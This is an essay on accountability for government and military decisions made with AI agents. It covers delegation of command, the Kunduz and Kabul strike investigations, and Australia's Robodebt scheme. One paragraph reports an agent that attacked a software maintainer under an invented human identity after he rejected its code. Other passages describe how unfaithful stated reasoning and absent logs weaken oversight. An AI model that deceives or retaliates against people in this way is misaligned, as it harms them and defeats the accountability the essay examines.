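# Accountability for government and military decisions made with AI agents

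## What an accountable decision requires, and what an AI agent is

Accountability in government and the armed forces means that people who hold public power must explain their use of it to someone who can act on the answer. A minister answers to parliament, an agency to auditors and courts, and a commander to superiors, investigators and occasionally a criminal tribunal. These overseers all need to know who made a decision, on what authority, with what information and for what reasons.

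Governments have begun to give parts of that work to AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing their own actions and using software tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) cites the launch in June 2026 of Agent Network, a US Department of War programme whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department also promised rigorous testing and oversight. Whether an officer who acts on such options can still account for the decision depends on what an account must contain and on what happens inside an agent.

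### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" loosely, as a near synonym for openness, integrity or good management. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens wrote that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

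The actor can be one official or a whole agency. The forum can be a superior, a minister, a court, an audit office, a parliament, or even a journalist. The obligation may be formal or informal, but it has to exist, because an actor who is free to give any account, or none, is not accountable. The actor first supplies information about what happened and, if something went wrong, explanations and justifications. The forum then tests whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally passes judgment.

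Bovens holds that accountability also requires possible consequences for the actor, though some scholars do not. Without that possibility, he argues, the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences do not have to occur. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone and still obtain redress, and an audit office that finds waste usually has to leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

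The definition excludes much that is treated as accountability. Publishing documents gives a forum material to use but obliges nobody in particular to read it, so even complete traceability (the property of a system that lets others reconstruct how an output or action came about) is only an input to accountability. Control is also broader than accountability, because an order, a spending limit or an off switch can direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify it.

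Large organisations present forums with a further difficulty, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. Many people work on a policy, some leave before its effects appear, and an outsider can hardly tell who contributed what. The forum can respond by holding the organisation liable as a body, holding the person at the top responsible, treating every member as answerable, or judging individuals on what each did. Armed forces and ministries mostly hold the person at the top responsible. This is quick and always identifies someone, but Bovens notes a moral objection when punishment is considered, because that person may have contributed very little.

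### Delegating authority, keeping responsibility

Commanders at the top answer for decisions made below them because they can delegate authority, the power to decide, but not responsibility, the duty to answer for the result. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) lets subordinates decide in the commander's name, but the commander remains accountable for the mission, the lives of subordinates and the use of resources. Its pages on accountability fill a gap that the country's Afghanistan Inquiry found. The US Army's *Army Command Policy* (2025) makes commanders responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do".

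In both texts, a commander may delegate portions of responsibility as well as authority, and the subordinate then answers to the commander for them. The commander keeps overall responsibility, so the usual slogan that one can delegate authority but never responsibility is not quite accurate. The Australian doctrine adds a condition that will matter for machines, which is that responsibility presupposes that the person has "the power and ability to do what is expected".

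British government rests on a civilian version of the rule. In *Carltona*, a 1943 case about the wartime requisition of a factory, the Court of Appeal accepted that officials could take decisions the law had given to ministers, because no minister could personally attend to thousands of them. According to the passage reprinted in the case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, the official's decision is legally the minister's, and the minister must answer to Parliament for it. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* gives a practical reason for holding the minister accountable. A minister who could reply "I did not decide that" would leave Parliament uninformed, and would be tempted to use the reply for failures while taking credit for successes.

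Delegation has legal limits, and a mistake about them can surface decades later. In July 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial in Northern Ireland. Adams twice tried to escape and received prison sentences for it in 1975. The law let junior ministers sign such orders, but the power arose only "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that the person was a terrorist suspect, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State had considered the case. A government lawyer noticed this weakness in 1974. The point came up because his opinion survived in a file that was opened under the 30-year rule for official records, and Adams learned of it in 2009. In *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the statute clearly required the Secretary of State's own decision, and it overturned the 45-year-old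 convictions. The ruling dismayed Policy Exchange, a think tank that feared it would weaken the *Carltona* principle.

Answering for a command and being criminally liable for it are different things, with different thresholds. In the Australian doctrine commanders are accountable for what happens on their watch whatever their personal knowledge or fault. Its model is the head of US Central Command, who testified publicly after a raid in Yemen in 2017 that killed a serviceman and between four and twelve civilians, and who accepted responsibility for all of it. (Bovens would also want to know what consequence he faced. The doctrine's account ends at the acceptance.)

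Criminal liability requires more. Command responsibility is a commander's liability for crimes by subordinates that he or she failed to prevent or punish, and the ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act*, a legal factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives four elements:

- the accused was a superior, with authority over the subordinate;
- the superior knew, or should have known, that the subordinate had committed the crime or was about to;
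- the superior had the ability to prevent it;
- the superior failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

International tribunals use "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent and punish crimes, rather than formal rank to decide whether someone is responsible as a superior. The required mental state varies by law. The Statute of the International Criminal Court holds military commanders responsible for crimes they should have known about, but civilian superiors only for crimes they knew about or consciously disregarded. Australian law requires knowledge or recklessness. A commander who orders a crime is directly liable, whether or not these tests are met.

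Command responsibility also assumes that the subordinate is a person. The judges who tried Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, tied a superior's liability to "a crime for which his subordinate is criminally responsible" (extract reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service). Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *No One to Blame* that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system. If software selects the wrong building and no human in the chain has committed a crime, command responsibility seems not to apply. The commander is still responsible for their own orders and must still answer to superiors.

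### The five questions

Put together, the definition and the rule about delegation yield five questions that a forum can put to any official decision.

1. Who had authority? Which person held the power to decide, where did it come from, and did the decision stay within its limits?
2. What did the people involved know, and what did they do?
3. Why did they do it?
4. Was it lawful and justified?
5. What consequence or remedy followed?

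The actor owes an account of its authority, knowledge and reasons. The forum judges whether the decision was lawful and justified. The last question covers both what happens to the actor and what the injured party gets.

For example, a single parent in the US Army must file a family care plan, which names the people who will look after the children during a deployment. The unit commander may send a representative to counsel the soldier and sign the counselling form, but under the Army's regulation only the commander may approve the plan. Suppose a soldier's plan is rejected and the soldier complains to an inspector general.

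The inspector would first check whether the commander made the decision himself or let a sergeant make it, which he would have to explain. The inspector could see what the commander knew from the attachments (a power of attorney, the guardian's signed acceptance, perhaps a custody order), and would then check whether he tested the plan and whether anyone contacted the guardian. The commander's reason for the decision might be that the guardian had stopped answering the telephone. The inspector can compare that reason with the regulation, which requires the commander to be satisfied that the plan "appears to be workable and durable". The soldier's remedy is to send in more evidence within 30 days of a first rejection, but the soldier cannot deploy until the commander approves a plan, and may eventually face separation from the Army.

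### Rules, classifiers and agents

Now suppose the unit brings in software to help. The simplest would be a fixed rule that rejects every plan with a missing attachment. Anyone can read the rule, run it again on the same file and get the same result, so what happened and why have short answers. Whether the rule is lawful is a separate matter, which no amount of correct execution settles. (This one would already be doubtful, since the regulation lets the commander consider extenuating circumstances.)

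A classifier is a model that sorts or scores cases using patterns in past ones. It might estimate each plan's chance of failing. Even if nobody can explain why a given plan scored 0.7, there is one input, one version of the model, one score and an identifiable person who decided what to do about it. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, mentions such a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which turns administrative data into risk scores for child welfare screening. He counts it among systems that work as delegated authority. That description seems too strong for a score that a screener can compare with the case file, though it would fit better if screeners had stopped opening the files.

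An agent would receive a goal, such as having all the care plans ready for approval by Friday, and would work out the steps itself. This resembles mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, and say a system has more of it the more it pursues goals without step-by-step instructions, acts on its surroundings without a person in between, and adjusts to unforeseen circumstances.

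The care-plan agent would work roughly as follows. A language model at its centre takes in text and produces text, and does nothing else. Every request to the model includes instructions. The developer writes some of them, on the agent's role and limits, the unit adds others, and the commander types the day's task into an interface. A program called an orchestrator sends the model the instructions and the task, receives a proposed next step, executes it, and returns the result to the model, which then proposes another step. The steps take effect through tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a search of the personnel database or an email to a guardian. Memory holds the material of the current session and, in many systems, notes that persist between sessions.

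For a bigger job, the orchestrator divides the task among sub-agents, each of which runs a similar loop and reports back. The designers may require human approval at some points, meaning that a person must accept a proposed action before the system takes it.

A log records the model's outputs, the tool calls and the messages between agents, with the time of each. An agent can run without a log, and the reference architecture by Richard and colleagues has no component for one, so somebody has to decide to build it and choose what it keeps. The log, the orders, the data and any reasons people wrote down together form the decision record, which a forum can use to reconstruct the decision.

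Richard and colleagues also distinguish between the model, the agent and the deployed system. The agent is the model plus memory, tools and an orchestrator. The deployed system also includes other agents, the human operators and their organisation. Some behaviour appears only in the deployed system, so good test results for a model are weak evidence of how a headquarters will perform with it.

### Why agents make the questions harder

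An agent is adaptive, so the same request can lead to different behavior on different days. This is partly because of memory. An agent that keeps notes between sessions is no longer the system that testers examined, even if its code is unchanged. To establish what information the agent had at a given moment, an investigator needs its memory as it stood then. The agent also selects which sources to query. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses the sources takes part in the decision, because its choice determines what information reaches the commander.

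Context can shift an agent's priorities without any instruction, which makes it unclear whose aim an action served. A model's output can also vary between runs, and because each step feeds the next, long chains of steps from identical starting points may end in quite different places. An investigator who runs the task again therefore gets a range of possible histories, which may not include the real one. Asking the model for its reasons may not explain the action either, because stated reasoning varies in faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what actually determined the answer. If a supplier replaces the model with a newer version, an earlier finding that its use was lawful and justified rests on tests of a system that is no longer running.

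An agent system is also decentralised, so no single component makes the whole decision. In a scenario from Richard and colleagues, a planning system receives a campaign objective and delegates to three sub-agents, which separately model supply, strike options and intelligence collection. It then merges their results into courses of action for the commander. One agent's output, often a summary in ordinary prose, becomes another's input. If the supply estimate is wrong and the strike options rest on it, each part may still look sensible by itself. Explaining what happened and why then depends largely on finding which agent caused the failure and at which step, which researchers call failure attribution. Authority is also weaker, because the set of tools and sub-agents can grow after certification beyond anything an official approved.

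Richard and colleagues inferred these effects from how agents work and from 240 documented testing practices, without running experiments. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems.

Santoro uses an invented example to explain why it gets harder to judge whether a decision was justified. A city lets a management platform set its own intermediate objectives, and investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well, although nothing malfunctions. Somebody decided how to balance equity against efficiency when they fixed the system's weights at the design stage, and the official who reviews the outputs never sees that judgement. An invented example is not evidence about real cities, but it does show that a forum may have to question the people who designed and authorised a system as well as the person who approved its output.

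For Nguyen and colleagues, consequences are the hardest part of accountability, because the problem of many hands now includes agents that no forum can punish. They argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, whatever anyone does, because nobody involved is capable of answering. They tested the idea on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. It used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. This is a single case from outside government. In a ministry or an army, the rules on delegation always oblige someone to answer, so the greater danger there is that this person can say very little about the decision.

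## How the US military investigated the Kunduz and Kabul strikes

US forces killed civilians by mistake in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, when they struck a hospital, and in Kabul in August 2021. Both strikes predate AI agents, so investigators could question the people who made the decisions. The inquiries show how well the armed forces could answer the five questions when people made every decision.

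### The investigation under Army Regulation 15-6

The US Army's usual procedure is an administrative investigation under Army Regulation 15-6. A commander appoints an officer to establish facts, preserve evidence, and report findings and recommendations. The officer does not impose punishment, and criminal investigations follow separate regulations. The Kunduz team worked under the U.S. Army's *AR 15–6* (2006). The U.S. Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016) replaced it in spring 2016, and the description below follows the newer text.

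Any commander can order a routine investigation. After a death, the order normally has to come from a general or an officer with equivalent legal powers. Since 2016, combat deaths of people outside the Department of Defense go to that officer's superior. Commanders should also refer a case to their superior if they have a conflict of interest, for example if the investigation will examine their own policies. The investigating officer must be impartial and should outrank anyone whose conduct is in question. A legal adviser assists throughout, and a lawyer (a different one, where possible) reviews the finished report.

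Courtroom rules of evidence mostly do not apply. The investigating officer may accept anything that a reasonable person would consider relevant, and Army personnel may not withhold necessary records unless a law or regulation allows it. Commanders can order service members and federal civilian employees to testify. Witnesses may refuse to give self-incriminating answers, and the officer may not hold that silence against them. If a witness refuses on any other ground, the legal adviser decides whether the witness can be ordered to answer. Investigators can invite other civilians, including contractors' employees, to testify but cannot compel them.

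The evidence for a finding must outweigh the evidence for the contrary conclusion, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. This is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. When weighing testimony, the officer considers the witness's demeanour, opportunity to know the facts and ability to recall them. The officer must cite the evidence for each finding.

The report then goes to an approval authority, usually the commander who ordered the investigation, who may accept, reject, change or add findings. Before taking adverse action against a soldier based on the report, the Army must show the soldier the relevant findings and evidence and give them at least ten days to reply. In Bovens's terms, the forum is part of the actor's own organisation.

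### Kunduz, 3 October 2015

The Taliban seized Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people, on 28 September 2015. US special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in two days later and held a police compound. On the night of 2 October an Afghan unit planned to take an intelligence building about 500 metres from that compound, and an AC-130U gunship flew in to support the ground force.

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital nearby. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to several headquarters, and at least 35 people received them by email, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The hospital had also been on the military's no-strike list for almost a year.

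None of this reached the gunship's crew. They took off 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing. Headquarters emailed them a file that included the hospital's location, but a communications system on the aircraft failed during the flight. An investigator later examined the computer and found from the time stamp that the email had arrived on 4 October, a day after the strike.

Over Kunduz, a threat from the ground pushed the gunship into a wider orbit, where its sensors located points less precisely. The coordinates of the intelligence building seemed to fall in an open field. The crew looked for a more plausible target and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They asked whether this was the target. The air controller, a soldier who spoke to the aircraft for the ground commander, consulted him and confirmed it within about 15 seconds. The crew then reported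 nine men walking around the compound. The controller replied that the Taliban held it, "so those 9 PAX [people] are hostile".

The crew came close to discovering the mistake. Once the gunship was directly overhead, the same coordinates pointed its camera at the intelligence building, which was the correct target. The camera operator told his colleagues that he wanted to be certain before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator asked the controller for a better description but never told him that the coordinates now matched a different building. The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate to the north and the intelligence building had none, so the crew decided that the hospital was the target.

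| Local time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | The crew is watching the hospital | Aircraft video and audio |
| About 02:02 | The ground commander's request to fire reaches the crew | Radio recording |
| 02:07 | The crew radios the target's coordinates to headquarters, which does not acknowledge them | Radio recording; investigators replayed garbled audio to establish who was speaking |
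| 02:08 | The gunship fires the first of 211 rounds | Aircraft recording |
| 02:19 | MSF telephones the special operations headquarters | Interview with the person who took the call |
| 02:25 or 02:33 | That headquarters realises that the target is the hospital | The report contains both times; an interview supports the later one |
| 02:38 | The order to cease fire reaches the crew | Radio recording |

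The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded, all non-combatants. By the time the Pentagon released the report in April 2016, the toll was 42 dead, according to *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016), an article from the Defense Department's news service.

On 17 October, General John Campbell, who commanded US forces and the NATO mission in Afghanistan, appointed Major General William Hickman to investigate the strike. Hickman took over from a brigadier general who had started on the day of the strike. Two other generals assisted him, and his team included specialists in gunships and targeting. Campbell gave him twelve questions to answer, including whether the two commanders involved should have known that the building was a hospital. In under four weeks, the team visited the hospital and the police compound and, according to the journalist Avci, interviewed more than 65 witnesses. The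 report is over 3,000 pages long, according to U.S. Central Command's *Oct 3 2015 Kunduz Trauma Center Strike. CENTCOM Summary Memo*.

Hickman found that nobody in the aircraft or on the ground knew they were attacking a hospital. He attributed the strike to leadership failures at many levels, beginning days before the first shot. The plan for the operation did not account for the no-strike list. Headquarters did not know which compound the gunship was watching, and did not order an immediate halt when MSF called. The ground commander and the aircraft's commander both failed to distinguish a military target from a civilian one, which violated the law of armed conflict and their rules of engagement.

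### The commander's account and the recordings

The ground commander had authority to call in fire to defend his own force, or designated partners, against an attack. He could not order fire to prepare the way for an assault without the approval of the top commander in Afghanistan. The lawfulness of his order therefore depended partly on why he gave it.

In an interview on 28 October he said he had acted in self-defence. He believed the Afghan convoy had stopped about 600 metres from its objective and was under fire. He had heard heavy automatic gunfire from that direction, and the Afghans had asked him to strike at once.

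U.S. Forces-Afghanistan compared this account with the other evidence. The gunship's video showed the convoy passing the airfield, about nine kilometres from the objective, without being shot at. Tracking data also placed it near the airfield. Investigators confirmed that the junction where the commander said the convoy had halted was not visible from the police compound. The controller had asked the crew by radio to "soften the target" for the Afghans but had not mentioned an attack on them. Hickman concluded that the commander's story was implausible and that he had wilfully violated the rules of engagement.

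The word "wilfully" is open to some doubt, because another finding that Campbell approved describes the tactical commander, apparently the same man, as unsure which authorities he was operating under that night. He might have broken the rules out of confusion.

The errors become clear only when one compares the recordings with the map, the convoy's position and what the people on the ground could see. Within hours of the strike, an officer in the special operations air command reviewed the recordings with his lawyer and believed that the crew had followed procedure, because they had confirmed the target and obtained the ground commander's authorisation.

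### Kabul, 29 August 2021

Three days after an attack killed 13 Americans at Kabul airport, a US Central Command strike cell in Qatar was looking for people who might be planning another attack. It followed Zemari Ahmadi, who was driving a white Toyota Corolla, for about eight hours, then killed him with a Hellfire missile. Ahmadi, 37, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile also killed nine members of his family. Seven of them were children, the youngest aged two, according to the names and ages published by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC).

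On 17 September General Frank McKenzie, the head of Central Command, announced the results of an investigation he had ordered into the Kabul strike. He called the strike a mistake and said as many as ten civilians had died (Seyler and Martinez, 2021, *US general admits drone strike near Afghan airport that killed 10*).

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered another review, this time from outside Central Command. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, had 45 days to complete it. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom were directly involved in the operation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

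Said found no violation of law, including the law of war. Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that he blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias here means that the strike cell formed a view of Ahmadi early and interpreted what it saw afterwards to fit that view. Said's review also found evidence, not apparent at the time, that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

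Much less is public than about Kunduz. The Pentagon classified the full report, to protect sources and methods according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and released a one-page summary. The Intercept (2021) noted that Said did not disclose the specific intelligence behind the strike. An outsider therefore knows the names that Said gave to the errors but cannot tell who assumed what, at which moment, or whether anyone objected. (The investigation of the later strike on a school in Minab is also unpublished.)

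### Why the outcomes differed

The US military disciplined 16 service members after the Kunduz strike and none after the Kabul strike. It court-martialled none of the 16 (Eckel, 2016, *USA: Pentagon says Afghan hospital strike not a war crime*).

Campbell accepted Hickman's answers to the twelve questions. He rejected parts of the broader findings, which he said did not concern the immediate cause of the strike, and replaced the recommendations with his own. The original recommendations are blacked out in the public version, so the public cannot see what he changed. He recommended that the commander of US forces, a post he held himself, consider action against 16 named people, and he forwarded at least one case to Special Operations Command.

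Campbell's role would be harder to defend under the conflict-of-interest rule in the 2016 regulation. Hickman had examined the tactical guidance for the NATO mission Campbell led and found that many units had trouble explaining it.

The Pentagon said it did not call the strike a war crime because that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts" and nobody involved knew the target was a medical facility (KPBS, 2016). This is compatible with the finding of a wilful violation, because a commander can knowingly exceed his authority to open fire without knowing what he is firing at.

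Critics did not accept the lack of intent as a reason to close the case. Donna McKay of Physicians for Human Rights told Avci that "mere reprimands" could not replace a full criminal investigation, and that some mistakes may be criminal. MSF had pressed for an independent inquiry, which the Pentagon refused. It received a two-hour oral briefing the day before the report came out, and did not see the text until the Pentagon put it online (Doctors Without Borders, 2016). Hickman's investigation had already found that the strike broke the law of armed conflict, but it was an administrative inquiry with a lower standard of proof, and determining criminal guilt was outside its task.

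The two outcomes probably differed because Hickman identified particular rules and the people who had broken them, while Said found no law broken and described errors of judgement spread across a team. Intent cannot explain the difference, since both strikes were mistakes. Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, to review Said's findings and make recommendations. OPB's *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021) reports that they recommended no discipline and that Austin agreed. The Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, said there was "not a strong enough case" for personal accountability, according to *No US troops to be punished over deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021).

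Kirby may have been right. Confirmation bias is common among people trying to do their jobs, and it is hard to punish one member of a team for a belief they all shared. This is the problem of many hands, here involving only people. But outsiders cannot check the judgement because the evidence for it is classified, and one of the two generals who made it led the command that had carried out the strike. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* objected to the secrecy. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticised the findings as too narrow. Said had repeatedly warned reporters not to generalise from a "very unique" strike, but the article argued that the whole drone programme relied on the same methods of identifying targets.

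The fifth question covers remedies as well as discipline. The United States made financial payments after the Kabul strike, according to Just Security, and a payment is a kind of remedy even if nobody is penalized.

### What investigators learned by asking

The Kunduz recordings were unusually complete. Investigators had the video, the radio traffic and the crew's private conversation, and could identify to the minute when the crew expressed doubts. But some of the most important facts came from questioning people.

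One of these was the source of the target description. Over the radio, the controller talked as though he could see the compound, at one point mentioning what the gunship's sensor was on "right now". The team learned from interviews and statements that neither he nor the ground commander could see it, and that they were passing on what Afghan partners had told them, partly through an interpreter. An investigator who had only the recordings could easily have believed, as the crew did, that the controller could see the compound.

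Testimony also gave the reasons for some decisions. A written statement from the aircraft said the crew had trusted a gate over a set of coordinates because the other compound had no northern gate, which left them with "100% certainty". The ground commander said that his main concern had been self-defence and that he wanted the gunship to concentrate on heavy weapons and strongpoints, but the controller had not relayed all of this to the crew. The commander also acknowledged, against his own interest, that headquarters might have given him the hospital's coordinates during the fighting.

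Witnesses can mislead, and the video contradicted the commander's story about the convoy. His interview was still useful because it committed him to a version of events that investigators could check. The procedure works best when a record exists separately from a person's account and someone compares the two.

Military investigators cannot compel everyone to answer questions. Soldiers suspected of an offence may stay silent, and they are often the people who know most. Hickman's team also interviewed several members of the Afghan forces, whom it could not compel to answer, and it still could not establish exactly who had passed information to the ground commander (the relevant passage of the report is partly redacted).

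If an agent had matched the coordinates to a building, its log would already have to contain what Hickman's team learned by asking people. The log would need to show that the target description came second-hand from people who could not see the target, and whether the agent had received the hospital's location and used it. Software can record this information reliably if somebody requires it. Recording why the agent preferred the gate to the coordinates is harder, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, and an investigator cannot assess its demeanour or rely on an oath or the threat of a penalty.

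The officers who used the agent would still have a duty to testify, but they might know only that it had recommended a building as a target. Engineers at the company that supplied the system would often be best able to explain the recommendation, but as contractors' employees they would have no duty to answer.

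## Robodebt: an automated welfare scheme that officials could not defend

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that Australia's federal government, known as the Commonwealth, used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It applied a fixed rule and involved no AI, so it should have been about the easiest kind of automation to account for. Officials also had much longer to notice their mistake than the gunship crew over Kunduz, who had about an hour to identify the right building. Robodebt ran for more than four years while lawyers, tribunals and charities pointed out the mistake.

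### The averaging rule

The benefits depended on what recipients earned each fortnight, which they reported themselves. The tax office also held income figures, but often for much longer periods. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court of Australia judgment approving the settlement of a class action, Justice Murphy described how the government combined the two. The system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights. If the average was higher than the reported income, the system treated the difference as a sign of overpayment and raised a debt unless the recipient supplied further information.

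Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no income. Robodebt divides her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 and gets A$1,000 a fortnight. She then appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was out of work.

The size of the false debt depends on the income test. Under a simplified test, a full fortnightly payment of A$550 falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would therefore cut the payment by A$450, and over 13 fortnights she would be assessed as owing A$5,850 when she owes nothing.

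Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight. Many people on benefits don't, because their work is casual or intermittent. Murphy thought this problem should have been obvious to the ministers and senior public servants in charge.

By late 2016 the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ. Murphy put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices later gave evidence to a public inquiry, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The inquiry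 put the scheme's net cost to the government at A$565 million, a figure cited in the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

### How the scheme ended, and who had known

In November 2019 the government gave up a test case just before trial. It had raised a robodebt against Deanna Amato, a local government employee, added a 10 per cent penalty and taken her tax refund. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, reports that the government conceded that all three steps were unlawful and agreed to pay her A$92 in interest. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the court's orders, made with both sides' consent, that the conclusion that she had a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", meaning that the evidence could not support it. Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, noted that legal experts had set out the scheme's legal and mathematical errors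 three years earlier.

Amato won because the government conceded the case. Without a full hearing, no official had to explain in court who had approved the rule or why.

Murphy came closer to addressing those questions in the class action. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful. He observed that one should usually choose a stuff-up over a conspiracy as the explanation.

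The Royal Commission was a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, who reported in July 2023. It received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard from 115 witnesses over 303 hours of hearings, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The chronology in LSJ begins with three events from before the scheme started: a departmental minute in June 2014, legal advice in November 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, and a brief to the minister in January 2015.

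The proposal that put the scheme to ministers was misleading. Holmes considered whether Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of the responsible department, had overlooked this, and concluded that she knew "but chose to stay silent". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes that finding and a broader finding of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation.

So the documents contradicted the stuff-up theory. Murphy was not careless, since he was deciding whether a settlement was fair, based on the evidence that one lawsuit had produced.

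Witnesses were of limited help to Holmes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained that it had to reconstruct events from emails, briefs and other papers because it had so little direct evidence of what had happened. The Kunduz investigators, by contrast, had excellent recordings but gaps that only interviews could fill.

Several of Holmes's recommendations would make it harder for officials to avoid creating such papers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that new policy proposals state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that point. An agency that receives draft legal advice would have three months to have it finalised or record why it was not. The Commission also recommended standards across the public service for documenting important decisions and discussions.

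### Compensation and unfinished reform

The government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero in 2020, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The class action settlement that Murphy approved in 2021 added A$112 million, including legal costs, to compensate people for interest on money the government should never have taken. The government also promised not to pursue the invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. It did not admit liability. A second class action, *Knox*, also led to a settlement, and parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to help with the payments, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

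The Commission recommended that people affected by an automated decision have a clear path to review. It said departments should disclose that they use automated decision-making, explain in plain language how it works, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The Commission counts 57, apparently because it includes an unnumbered call to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents. However, the Commission had asked the government only to "consider" acting on a legal framework for automation and on the audit body. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government promised to consider both, which committed it to very little.

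Neither had become law by September 2026. In July the government included a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies in its *AI Consumer safety priorities*, with the Attorney-General to develop it. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, and would require explanations, a public register of systems and a power for humans to override high-risk ones. The bill was still before parliament that month.

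The government's main binding policy applies only to AI. Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, points out that most automated decision-making does not use AI, so the policy would not cover a second Robodebt. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

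### What administrative law asks of a decision

Administrative law governs how officials use their powers. The person who makes a decision must have the legal power to make it and must base it on relevant evidence. Anyone affected by the decision can usually ask for reasons and appeal.

Robodebt's problems with legal power and evidence were one problem, because the Social Security Act allowed the government to recover a benefit only if the person had not been entitled to it. Entitlement depended on the person's income in each fortnight. Murphy's declaration therefore invalidated decisions that relied solely on averaged tax data, with nothing to suggest that the person had earned a steady income. The same average might have been acceptable alongside other evidence, such as an employer's letter confirming a constant wage.

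Australian courts do not recognise a general duty to give reasons, so the duty comes from statutes such as the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977. That Act lets people affected by many kinds of decision request the findings of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons. Few officials would have wanted to sign an honest statement of reasons for a robodebt, which would have read roughly: "We assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight, and we have no evidence that you did." UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a research centre that made a submission to the Commission, proposed that automated systems should record which legal rules they applied to which facts, which agency made the decision and how its legal mandate covered it.

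People had a right of appeal and used it successfully. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed welfare decisions, repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia. But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the scheme continued to issue notices calculated the same way to everyone else. The Commission recommended that the departments tell their senior officers about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings on social security.

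Appeals can also fail because the reviewer has no power over the software. Drawing on media reports, Chaney describes an aged-care tool that determines a person's support package from a clinical assessment entered by a human assessor. Neither the assessor nor a reviewer can override the result. A reviewer can only reassess the person and re-enter the information, so a review cannot correct an error in the formula.

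### Whether an automated letter is a decision

Before anyone can appeal, there has to be a decision, and one Australian case casts doubt on whether a computer-generated letter qualifies.

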